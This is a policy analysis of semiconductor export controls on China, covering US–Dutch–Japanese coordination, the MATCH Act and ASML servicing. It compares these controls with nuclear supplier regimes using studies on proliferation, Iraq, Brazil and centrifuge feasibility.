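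In principle, China and the Western suppliers could agree to keep powerful AI systems from terrorists or North Korea, much as the nuclear powers agreed to limit the spread of the bomb. A group for that purpose would need China as a member, so it could not also be the group that denies China lithography machines. For now, the United States gives priority to denying China those machines.

### Taiwan

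Taiwan belongs to neither the NSG nor Wassenaar. The United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea belong to both, but none of them recognises Taiwan as a state. If they invited it to join a formal group, China would probably treat the invitation as a step towards recognition and punish the members that depend most on Chinese trade. But without Taiwan, the group would lack the government that licenses TSMC's exports.

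The nuclear regime suggests a way around this, because a government can follow the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) without joining it. The NSG asks such a government to write to the head of the IAEA and declare that it will follow both sets of guidelines. The group's chair then tells it about any changes. Taiwan could not easily send that letter, since the IAEA does not treat it as a member state, but a chip group could choose a less formal method. It could publish its list and conditions, and Taiwan could enact them in its own law and announce that it had done so.

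This would not be a big change for Taiwan. Its dual-use list already follows the EU's, so it tends to adopt the EU's additions after a delay. In June 2025 it also began requiring licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Other institutions deal with Taiwan without treating it as a state. The World Trade Organization admitted it as a "separate customs territory", and the IAEA still applies safeguards there under older agreements that also involve the United States.

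A chip group would have to decide how much to share with a participant like Taiwan. A Taiwanese licensing officer who never sees denial notices can't recognise a buyer that Japan turned away the week before. Members could pass notices to Taipei one by one, if the group's confidentiality rules allowed it. They could also consult Taiwan before changing the list. Similarly, under the NSG's 2008 decision, the chair consults India on proposed amendments, but India can't block them. India accepted those terms and applied for full membership eight years later.

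## How the United States, the Netherlands and Japan coordinate on chipmaking tools

The three governments that license most advanced chipmaking tools have never formed a group, and they have no common list or published terms. Since October 2022, the United States has usually tightened its own rules first and then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. Both have done so only partly, months later and through their own laws. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a law that would give them a deadline.

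### The understanding of January 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS, the American licensing agency, announced its first broad controls on chips and chipmaking tools for China. The controls required a licence to send certain tools anywhere in China, and included the catch-all rule for factories that made advanced chips. A factory counted as advanced if it made logic chips at 16 nm or below, working memory at 18 nm or below, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. American citizens also needed a licence to help such a factory, even if they worked for a foreign company.

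Within days, American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of the Chinese memory maker YMTC, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. ASML's Dutch engineers could keep serving them, and Tokyo Electron could take orders that Lam Research and Applied Materials had to turn down. The United States had accepted this risk, hoping its allies would soon adopt similar rules.

Officials from the three countries met in Washington and reached an understanding on 27 January 2023, but published nothing. An American deputy commerce secretary confirmed the deal a few days later but would not discuss it, and ASML said only that the governments had moved towards an agreement covering lithography and other advanced tools. The governments probably kept quiet to avoid provoking China, and the Dutch and Japanese had an interest in presenting the later rules as their own decisions.

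ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that Congress sees the MATCH Act as the logical result of allies failing to keep their commitments. Outsiders can't judge that complaint because the commitments are secret. The nuclear suppliers' London guidelines, by contrast, were written down, and once they were published anyone could compare a sale with them.

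### What the Netherlands and Japan adopted

Japan's trade ministry proposed its rules on 31 March 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. They added 23 types of equipment to Japan's control list, covering cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. Exporters could get a simplified bulk licence for 42 friendly destinations but needed individual approval for China.

The Dutch trade minister announced the Dutch controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023, and they took effect on 1 September. They covered some deposition tools and ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards. The government relied on an EU law that lets member states add items to the common list for reasons of public security. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules named China. Late in 2023 the Dutch government also partly revoked a licence it had given ASML, so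 a few Chinese customers did not get machines they had ordered.

In October 2023 BIS extended its controls to the slightly older NXT:1980Di if the machine was going to an advanced Chinese factory. BIS claimed control even if the machine contained only a trace of American content, unless the country exporting the machine had put it on its own control list.

For almost a year, ASML therefore needed the US government's permission to ship some of its older Dutch-built machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government regained control of these licensing decisions by adopting the American threshold and adding the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to its own control list, a change ASML welcomed. The MATCH Act would now give the Dutch roughly the same choice for every important tool.

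Japan added scanning electron microscopes and some other items to its control list in September 2024, and the Netherlands added more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. The three countries' lists are now fairly similar, but the governments differ more in whom and what they can regulate.

| Can the government require a licence for... | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
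| listed tools leaving its territory? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| unlisted goods for an advanced Chinese chip factory? | Yes | Mainly for military or weapons uses | Mainly for military or weapons uses |
| foreign tools made with its technology? | Yes | No | No |
| repair work by its citizens in China? | Yes, at advanced factories | Mainly for military or weapons uses | Mainly if they transfer listed technology |

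American officials also combine countrywide controls, which restrict a tool for all of China, with end-user controls, which restrict sales to named companies or factories. The Dutch and Japanese rules mostly restrict the tool and leave officials to judge the customer case by case. A Chinese chipmaker under heavy American restrictions can therefore still buy an unlisted tool from Tokyo Electron, and a listed one if Japanese officials approve the sale.

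### Servicing

Engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron work full-time at customers' sites, where they recalibrate machines and replace parts before they fail. American companies can no longer do this for advanced Chinese factories, but according to ChinaTalk, the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service tools there, including models the two governments would no longer let them sell.

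Export law is poorly suited to controlling repairs to machines already in China. Many of ASML's engineers there are Chinese and were hired locally. If one of them repairs a machine in Shanghai with a part from a local warehouse, nothing leaves the Netherlands, so there is no export for Dutch officials to license. They can control the spare parts, software and technical data that ASML sends from the Netherlands. The United States had the same problem with its own companies and solved it by regulating what Americans do as well as what they ship. In October 2023 it exempted Americans working for companies based in allied countries from these rules, which let ASML's American engineers resume repairs in China.

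In April 2024 the head of BIS travelled to the Netherlands to ask for limits on servicing, with little public result. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect unserviced tools to stop working within a year, but the article expresses doubt because the Chinese engineers would stay behind and the factories could hire them at a higher salary.

If servicing were banned, China would find parts harder to replace than engineers. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and the replacement usually comes from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, or from the Japanese company Gigaphoton. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply one, and unauthorised dealers sell copies of many other parts. The ban would hurt China most in lithography, because it already makes etching and deposition tools at or near the level its advanced factories need.

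Servicing in China probably makes up a smaller share of allied companies' income than ChinaTalk's estimate of up to 25 per cent, which seems to confuse Chinese and worldwide figures. *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that servicing and upgrades across all countries made up 25.1 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025, or €8.19 billion.

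ASML's revenue from servicing machines in China can be estimated from its accounts. The company's total sales were about €32.7 billion, of which machines accounted for about €24.5 billion. China bought 33 per cent of the machines by value, or roughly €8.1 billion. ASML's total sales in China were €9.52 billion, which leaves about €1.4 billion for servicing, or between 4 and 5 per cent of the company's sales. Only some of that servicing revenue came from the advanced factories that the United States wants to cut off.

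### The foreign direct product rule, step by step

BIS has written several versions of the foreign direct product rule for different purposes, and issued one for chipmaking tools in December 2024. Suppose a South Korean company wants to sell a deposition tool to a chipmaker in Wuhan. Its lawyers would work through these questions:

1. **Is the tool one of the types BIS has specified?** If not, this version of the rule does not apply, although others might.
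2. **Did American technology help to make it?** The tool qualifies if its maker used certain American designs or software directly, or if the factory's main equipment came from such technology. It also qualifies if it contains a chip from a factory of that kind. Almost every chip factory has some American equipment, and every modern tool contains chips, so nearly all tools qualify.
3. **Is it going to China or another country under an American arms embargo?** Wuhan is in China, so it is.
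4. **Which country is it leaving from?** BIS exempts exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea is not among them.
5. **Has BIS issued a licence?** The South Korean company needs one, and BIS would probably refuse.

A Japanese company selling an identical tool from Japan would stop at the fourth question and apply to its own trade ministry. BIS issued a second version at the same time, with the same exemption, which covers a longer list of tools if the customer is one of certain Chinese factories on the Entity List.

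BIS granted the exemption to countries that had adopted equivalent controls or that it expected to do so. A similar BIS exemption covers the newer items that Russia had blocked in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but a country qualifies for it one item at a time, as it adopts each control. The exemption for toolmaking countries covers the whole country at once, so the Netherlands keeps it even if Dutch rules on a particular tool or on servicing are looser than the American ones.

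In July 2024 the press reported that American officials were considering a harsher measure, applying the foreign direct product rule to ASML and Tokyo Electron, if the allies did not tighten their controls. The Dutch extended their controls in September, and the United States granted the exemption in December. The order of events suggests a bargain, though the governments have not described it as one.

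The rule works because foreign companies depend on the United States. If ASML broke it, American officials could fine the company, cut it off from American parts and, in ChinaTalk's account, seize its assets. They could do very little to a toolmaker that bought nothing American and did no business in the United States, and China is trying to create such companies.

### From negotiation to compulsion

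The MATCH Act would withdraw the exemption from allies that do not match American rules. The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), dates from 2 April. The sponsors of the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* include the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer.

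The April bill and Baumgartner's June amendment follow the same sequence. American agencies first list the Chinese factories that produce advanced chips and the chokepoint equipment, meaning tools that China cannot make in comparable quality and volume. Diplomats immediately ask each allied supplier country to restrict exports of the listed tools to anywhere in China and to stop supplying the listed factories. At the deadline, the agencies must either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country has done this or name those that have not. The United States must then control the exports of any named country itself.

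| | April 2026 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies list tools and factories | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Agencies tell Congress about the diplomacy | Within 90 days | Within 120 days |
| Allies must have matching controls | Within 150 days | Within 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Shipments to listed factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
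| Servicing at listed factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |

The length of the allies' deadline matters. After the January 2023 understanding, Japan took 177 days to bring its rules into force and the Netherlands took 217, so both would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one. Both governments had also agreed in advance to act in 2023, which the Dutch have not done this time.

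The June amendment drops the policy of denial for servicing, but officials could still apply a presumption of denial. The amendment requires the agencies to certify every year that officials review servicing applications "under the same standard", and the preceding sentence sets a presumption of denial for exports.

Baumgartner's text gives the United States two ways to take control. BIS could claim jurisdiction over the finished machine, as it does under the foreign direct product rule. The amendment would make that easy, because it covers foreign products with any controlled American content, and any product containing a chip that officials presume was made with American technology. BIS could also restrict only the parts. It already licenses the light sources that Cymer ships from San Diego, and could forbid ASML to use them in machines for listed factories. That would be easier to defend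 legally, since the parts come from the United States.

The bill's countrywide controls would not apply to existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an. An ally that later adopted matching controls could go back to regulating its own exports, but if it then weakened those controls, even by granting licences more generously, the United States would have to step in again within 60 days. The agencies could not use the extension in a way that harmed American companies' technological lead over allied competitors. That condition has little to do with Chinese chips and gives some support to the suspicion that the bill is partly about market share.

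Congress has changed the bill several times. The April version named 15 Chinese companies in its preamble, including the toolmakers NAURA and AMEC. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the House committee removed a complete ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures.

Supporters then attached the bill to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July the Senate's leaders planned to include it in a package of agreed changes, along with two bills on AI chips, according to a report reprinted by Senator Jim Banks' office (*Tech*, 2026). Senate Democrats then voted against opening debate on the defence bill, for unrelated reasons. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (LegiScan, *US HB8800*).

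The last obstacle in Congress was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate banking committee. He first supported the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the version then under negotiation would give allies 150 days to align their controls. The June amendment had allowed 240. The negotiators had also softened the rule on servicing, so a company like ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban.

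The bill was not law as of 5 December, and Congress expected to vote around the middle of the month. The Dutch news agency ANP, in Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), saw almost no chance of defeat as long as the measure stayed in the defence bill.

### Fairness and sovereignty

Supporters of the bill mostly argue from fairness, saying that American toolmakers gave up Chinese customers while Dutch and Japanese companies kept theirs. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also argues that restrictions on named companies are easy to evade because a restricted chipmaker can order through a front company. Countrywide controls avoid this problem because officials don't have to work out who is behind an order. American Compass and two other conservative groups made a similar case in a letter to the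 House leadership, saying that China was exploiting gaps in the controls.

The complaint is partly fair, because American engineers have to leave factories where Japanese companies' staff continue to work, and the factories keep running. But the United States chose to act first, knowing that its companies might lose business, and its allies never publicly agreed to the same terms.

European officials say they already control their exports well. According to Chen, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "there is no leakage" and that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The House select committee found that foreign toolmakers undercut American ones, but those sales were legal under Dutch and Japanese law, so the Europeans don't count them as leaks.

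The Dutch government mainly objects to another country deciding its policy. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. He called opposition to the bill a matter of national interest, and his first aim was to have it removed from the defence bill. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government also told Politico the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners.

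The Dutch parliament has since written to American lawmakers that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead they were meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). On 4 December he announced a direct appeal to Congress.

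ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29 per cent in 2025. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a Taiwanese press report (葉, 2026), cites a JPMorgan estimate that the MATCH Act would reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. That would be a serious loss but would not threaten the company's survival. The report also quotes a senior European official as saying that the White House responded to complaints by calling the bill an initiative of Congress.

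### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States backed down in the closest precedent for controlling allies' exports on the grounds that they use American technology. In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law. President Reagan blamed Moscow and stopped American companies from selling equipment for a Soviet pipeline to carry Siberian gas to western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, even for contracts they had already signed.

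European companies were building several of the pipeline's turbines to General Electric's designs. Their governments had received no warning and wanted the gas so that they would depend less on OPEC oil. Britain forbade its companies to obey the American order, and France ordered its companies to deliver. The United States punished some of the companies by barring them from American oil and gas technology. In November 1982 Reagan lifted the sanctions, saying that the allies had agreed to study stricter rules on trade with the Soviet bloc. France immediately denied that it had agreed to this.

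ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act differs from the 1982 case. The United States has negotiated over chipmaking tools for years, so the bill is no surprise. The Dutch and Japanese governments have also quietly accepted that American law can stop banned tools from being smuggled through third countries. In 1982 the allies thought that vital national interests were at stake, whereas the MATCH Act threatens the income of a few companies.

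The last of these points is weak, because Dutch ministers and members of parliament describe the bill as a threat to national security. A stronger difference is that ASML depends more on American parts. It can't build an EUV machine without the light source from San Diego, whereas the European turbine makers could finish most of the work without further American help, and one French company could make the crucial rotors itself. If the Dutch government ordered ASML to ignore American law, as France did with its turbine makers, the company might obey and then be unable to build its best machines.

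European governments have legal tools they lacked in 1982. A 1996 blocking statute forbids EU companies to comply with certain American laws, and the Commission could propose adding this one. Since 2023 the EU has also been able to answer economic coercion with tariffs and other restrictions. Chen reports that France's trade minister said "all European Union instruments remain available", but that France would not react impulsively. The blocking statute would probably not help ASML much. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, most large European companies left Iran despite the statute, because the American market was worth more to them.

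### American chips for China

While pressing allies to tighten controls on chipmaking tools, the United States has relaxed some of its own controls on chips. In July 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in August it arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, and rules followed in January 2026.

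The two policies can be reconciled. Chip sales earn money for American companies and give China less reason to buy from Huawei, while tool controls keep China from making enough chips to do without Nvidia's. But an ally can also see the United States as asking it to give up tool sales for the sake of security, while the American government allows sales of the finished chips and takes a share of the proceeds. The Dutch have to weigh a sure loss at ASML against a security gain that the American government does not always seem to value.

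Sales of the H200 to China have been small. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal. It still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in a single quarter, slightly less than ASML's average quarterly sales there in 2025. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills attached to the defence bill, would ban sales of Nvidia's more recent Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If Congress passes both this act and the MATCH Act, the allies will have less reason to complain of a double standard.

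### China's answer

China has retaliated against the United States several times. In May 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying chips from the American memory maker Micron. In December 2024, a day after BIS tightened its controls on tools, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban a year later as part of a truce. Its October 2025 rule on rare earths went further, because it could have stopped toolmakers in any country from getting materials they needed.

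The Netherlands came under similar pressure from China in the same month, in a dispute unrelated to lithography. The Dutch government had issued an order giving it control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, and European carmakers began to run short of parts. The Dutch government suspended the order in November. A government that joins the United States in restricting exports to China therefore has to expect economic harm well beyond the companies whose products it restricts.

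Beijing has also objected to the current bills. In July 2026 its embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing has meanwhile courted the Dutch. When the Dutch foreign minister visited Beijing on 25 November, the two governments said they would keep consulting each other on export controls, according to Chen.

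ChinaTalk suggests that China may respond less harshly to a law than to a presidential decision, because the administration could say that Congress had left it no choice. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told Congress that he finds it useful to be able to refer Chinese negotiators to "the Hill". A law might therefore protect the United States from some retaliation, but it would not protect the Netherlands or Japan, whose governments would have to adopt the controls themselves to keep the United States from regulating their exports.

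### Pax Silica

The United States has one standing forum with its technology partners, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. Its first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia. India and others joined in 2026. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign the declaration there.

Pax Silica deals mainly with supply. Its members want to invest together in minerals, chip factories, data centres and energy, and to depend less on China for them. The State Department also lists protecting sensitive technology from "countries of concern" among the initiative's aims, which is the nearest it comes to export controls. But the declaration is not legally binding and has no control list, licensing terms, or duty to refuse a buyer or report a refusal, so a signatory can sell China any chipmaking tool that its own law allows.

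## Whether supplier controls slowed nuclear programmes and Chinese chipmaking

Supplier controls have delayed buyers of both nuclear and chipmaking technology, but nobody can say exactly by how much. Suppose a government asks for an enrichment plant, every supplier refuses, and ten years later it still has no bomb. The refusals may be the reason, but in that time the government may also have joined the NPT, gained a nuclear-armed ally, run short of money or lost interest. And if it dropped the idea after the first refusal, it probably never started a weapons programme that researchers could count.

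The United States began threatening would-be nuclear states with sanctions in the mid-1970s, just as the London group was restricting supply. In a set of reviews published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, MacDonald points out that this timing makes the effect of American policy hard to separate from everything else. It also makes the effect of the suppliers' controls harder to isolate.

Breaches of supplier controls are better documented than successes, but their effects are still hard to interpret. In the 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers. Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) recounts that the range at which Americans could detect Soviet submarines fell from about a hundred miles to five. The machines cost $17 million, and the Pentagon estimated that making up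 for them would cost $30 billion. However, Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived, so the sale can't explain the whole change.

### Does nuclear help lead to the bomb?

Most statistical studies examine supplier controls indirectly, by testing whether countries that received nuclear help were more likely to seek or get the bomb. If they were, withholding help should make countries less likely to do so.

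In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete it, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

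*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) looked only at "sensitive" help: weapon designs, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or assistance in building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Twelve countries received such help between 1945 and 2000, and nine countries acquired nuclear weapons. China, Israel and Pakistan did both.

Kroenig estimated a hazard model, which compares countries' chances of acquiring the bomb in a given year if they don't already have it. In this kind of model, each factor multiplies the chance by eᵇ, where b is a number estimated from the data. For sensitive help b was 2.093, after allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and several other things:

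e^2.093 ≈ 8.1, or an increase of 711 per cent

Among the 18 countries that ever had a weapons programme, the coefficient was 1.478, which makes the chance about 4.4 times as high. The margins of error are very wide, as Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95 per cent range of roughly 2 to 28 times for all countries and barely above 1 to 17 times for those with programmes.

A larger problem is that suppliers choose whom to help. The Soviet Union helped China partly because it wanted China to be able to deter an American attack, so it had picked a country determined to get the bomb. Kroenig tried to correct for this by pairing each recipient with a similar country that got no help, and the estimated effect grew to more than 13 times. But the pairs are similar only in things like income and alliances. The data don't measure how badly a government wanted the bomb, which the supplier may have known.

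The coding is also open to question. Kroenig presents Egypt as a country that never built a bomb because it could not find a supplier, yet the list of recipients includes Egypt, for French help with reprocessing from 1980. In the same model, having enough heavy industry multiplied the chance of acquiring the bomb by about 31, far more than foreign help did.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) tested whether power reactors have the effect that Fuhrmann attributed to civil help in general. Miller objects that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor. Miller counted only reactors that were running or under construction, and calculated how often countries started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000.

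| Country's situation in a given year | Chance of starting a weapons programme that year |
|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running | 0.17% |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 0.20% |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 0.51% |

The last two rows are weak evidence for the usual fear about reactors, because they rest on only about 15 programme starts, four of them in countries with a reactor running or under construction. These counts come from multiplying the percentages by the number of observations. Once Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the difference shrank to 40 per cent higher odds for countries with reactors, which could easily be chance. Countries that sought a bomb while they had a nuclear energy programme were also about as likely to get one as those that had no such programme (four of nine, compared with three of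 eight).

Miller gives the suppliers some of the credit. A country with power reactors attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and most such countries import their fuel, so they have more to lose from sanctions. One of Miller's examples is American pressure over sales of sensitive nuclear plants in the 1970s. Gibbons, in *Supply to Deny*, also argues that studies of nuclear assistance overlook how supply has strengthened nonproliferation efforts.

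Kroenig's and Miller's findings conflict less than they first appear to. Together they suggest that enrichment and reprocessing plants make a bomb more likely, while power reactors under safeguards make little difference. This fits the NSG's practice of allowing reactor sales on conditions and restricting sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. But neither study measures the effect of refusing a sale.

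### Delay in Iraq, substitution in Brazil

Few specialists claim that export controls can stop a determined government. The Office of Technology Assessment told Congress in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) that controls raise the cost and difficulty of a weapons programme, giving other measures more time to work. Koch, a political scientist, argued in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that a programme that continues after a supplier refuses an export may have to take a slower route, and that political change may overtake it before it finishes.

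Iraq took the slower route. Israel bombed its French-built Osirak reactor in 1981, and no government would openly sell it an enrichment plant. According to Kroenig, Iraqi engineers tried centrifuges, chemical enrichment, ion exchange and lasers before they settled on electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as wasteful. This method sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of heavier atoms less, so they land in a different place from the lighter ones. The magnets use a great deal of electricity, but Iraq could build much of the equipment itself. It had still not built a bomb after ten years and billions of dollars.

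Miller thinks Iraq was probably only a few years from a bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Other governments had made almost no use of the delay because they didn't know about the programme. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought the country could build a bomb by the 1990s only if it imported a large reactor. The delay mattered in the end because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost a war that other countries fought mainly for reasons other than its nuclear programme.

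Brazil eventually developed the centrifuge technology it could not buy. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that in 1954 it secretly sent chemists to West Germany to study centrifuges and tried to buy some, but the American occupation authorities refused to allow the sale. Brazil got a few machines some years later, but they were too weak to be much use. In the 1975 nuclear deal, West Germany offered the nozzle process because its partners in Urenco would not release centrifuge technology. The Brazilian navy started a secret centrifuge project in 1979, alongside the inspected civilian programme. The project first enriched a small amount of uranium in 1982, and the government announced this in 1987.

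Industrial production took much longer. Brazil opened an enrichment plant at Resende in 2006, and EBC's *Brazil develops own uranium enrichment technology* (2006) reported that the government expected the country to be self-sufficient by 2016. Brazil missed that target and still buys some enrichment abroad.

Brazil therefore took about seven years after the 1975 deal to enrich uranium in a laboratory and 31 years to open an industrial plant. The refusals can't explain the whole delay, since Brazil was short of money for much of the period. But its politics changed in the meantime. Military rule ended in 1985, Brazil and Argentina agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants, and Brazil joined the NPT in 1998. Inspections were therefore in place before Brazil could enrich uranium on an industrial scale.

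### Kemp's case against technology controls

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that controls on centrifuges no longer work because nearly all states can build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any material that suppliers could control. Kemp draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. A small centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect. Kemp, a former State Department adviser, concludes that governments should work on the reasons countries want a bomb.

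Some of the best evidence that a small team can build centrifuges without buying the components comes from an American experiment. Around 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to find out how hard it would be to build centrifuges. According to Kemp, as summarised by the National Security Archive, a team of no more than 15 people learned to make every component itself and ran a working cascade (a set of linked centrifuges) within 15 months. A company report concluded that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build, according to the Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

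The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team started from a Soviet design that already worked, belonged to one of the most capable nuclear contractors in the world, and built only a small cascade. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and producing 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, one bomb's worth, from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. A simple centrifuge does roughly one SWU a year, so a country would need about 5,000 machines, plus spares, to produce that much each year.

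The historical record also counts somewhat against Kemp. *Preventing Illegal Exports*, from exportcontrols.info, found that enrichment programmes have generally needed more foreign help than plutonium separation. Kemp could reply that Pakistan and Iran imported designs and parts because this was quicker, and could have managed without them. If so, blocking those imports would still have slowed their programmes.

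Kemp concedes part of this in MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview about the study. Technology was a barrier that gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, and some governments still can't organise a research programme well enough to build centrifuges. Technical obstacles make such a government's problems worse. Iraq was possibly one of these governments, and Libya was another. Libya bought centrifuge parts and designs through Abdul Qadeer Khan's covert network but never got a plant running.

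Kemp seems right that a competent industrial state could build centrifuges, and most such states have chosen not to build a bomb. Export controls matter more for governments that want the bomb but are bad at engineering. This group is small, but it includes some of the governments that worried suppliers most.

### What China bought before the controls

Chip controls have a shorter record than nuclear controls, but the data are better. Toolmakers publish their sales by country every quarter, and these figures show that Chinese factories stocked up before the Dutch controls took full effect. The table gives China's percentage share of ASML's machine sales.

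| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | 24 | 46 | 39 |
| 2024 | 49 | 49 | 47 | 27 |

The Dutch controls took effect in September 2023, but ASML could use its existing licences until the end of the year. Chinese customs recorded $1.1 billion of lithography imports from the Netherlands in December 2023, about eleven times as much as a year earlier. ASML attributed the surge partly to old orders. It said it had been delivering less than half of what Chinese customers wanted, and caught up when other chipmakers postponed their machines in 2023. So many machines were probably available because of this backlog, and Chinese customers were probably so keen to take delivery because of the coming controls.

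China's total spending on chipmaking tools rose from $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Most of that went on tools for older chips, but it gave China a large stock of useful machines. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026), a paper advocating the MATCH Act, says that China has imported hundreds of immersion DUV machines from the Netherlands. This is plausible, since ASML sold more than 120 of them worldwide in each of 2023 and 2024.

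Buyers stocked up on chips too. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model it released in May 2024 on Nvidia A100s it had reportedly bought before October 2022. It trained its better-known R1 model on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1 was good enough that the Nasdaq fell 3.1 per cent in a day. R1's performance is weak evidence about whether the controls work, because Nvidia could sell H800s to China before the controls covered them.

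### What Chinese factories make

The most reliable evidence on Chinese production comes from engineers who buy finished products and take the chips apart. The Canadian firm TechInsights found a 7 nm chip from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022, and another in a Huawei phone in 2023. In December 2025 it found that Huawei's newest phone chip was made with a better SMIC process, close to 5 nm but not as dense as the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

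TSMC began mass production at 7 nm in 2018, and SMIC was shipping its 7 nm mining chip by 2021, about three years later. TSMC started on 5 nm in 2020, and SMIC came close to it about five and a half years later. By this rough measure, the gap grew after the Dutch government withheld EUV machines, as one would expect if the refusal worked. But each new generation is harder to make than the last, so the gap might have grown somewhat anyway.

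Taking a chip apart doesn't show how many others failed. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and SMIC doesn't publish it. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield for Huawei's AI chips was close to 40 per cent, up from about 20 per cent a year earlier. The improvement matters a great deal:

working chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield

SMIC could double its output of Huawei's Ascend chips without buying new machines if it raised its yield from 20 to 40 per cent. About 80 chips the size of the Ascend 910B fit on a standard wafer, so 5,000 wafers a month (a hypothetical figure) would hold 4.8 million chips a year. At a yield of 20 per cent, 960,000 of them would work, and at 40 per cent, 1.92 million would. The more powerful 910C combines two such chips, so the output would be 480,000 or 960,000 accelerators.

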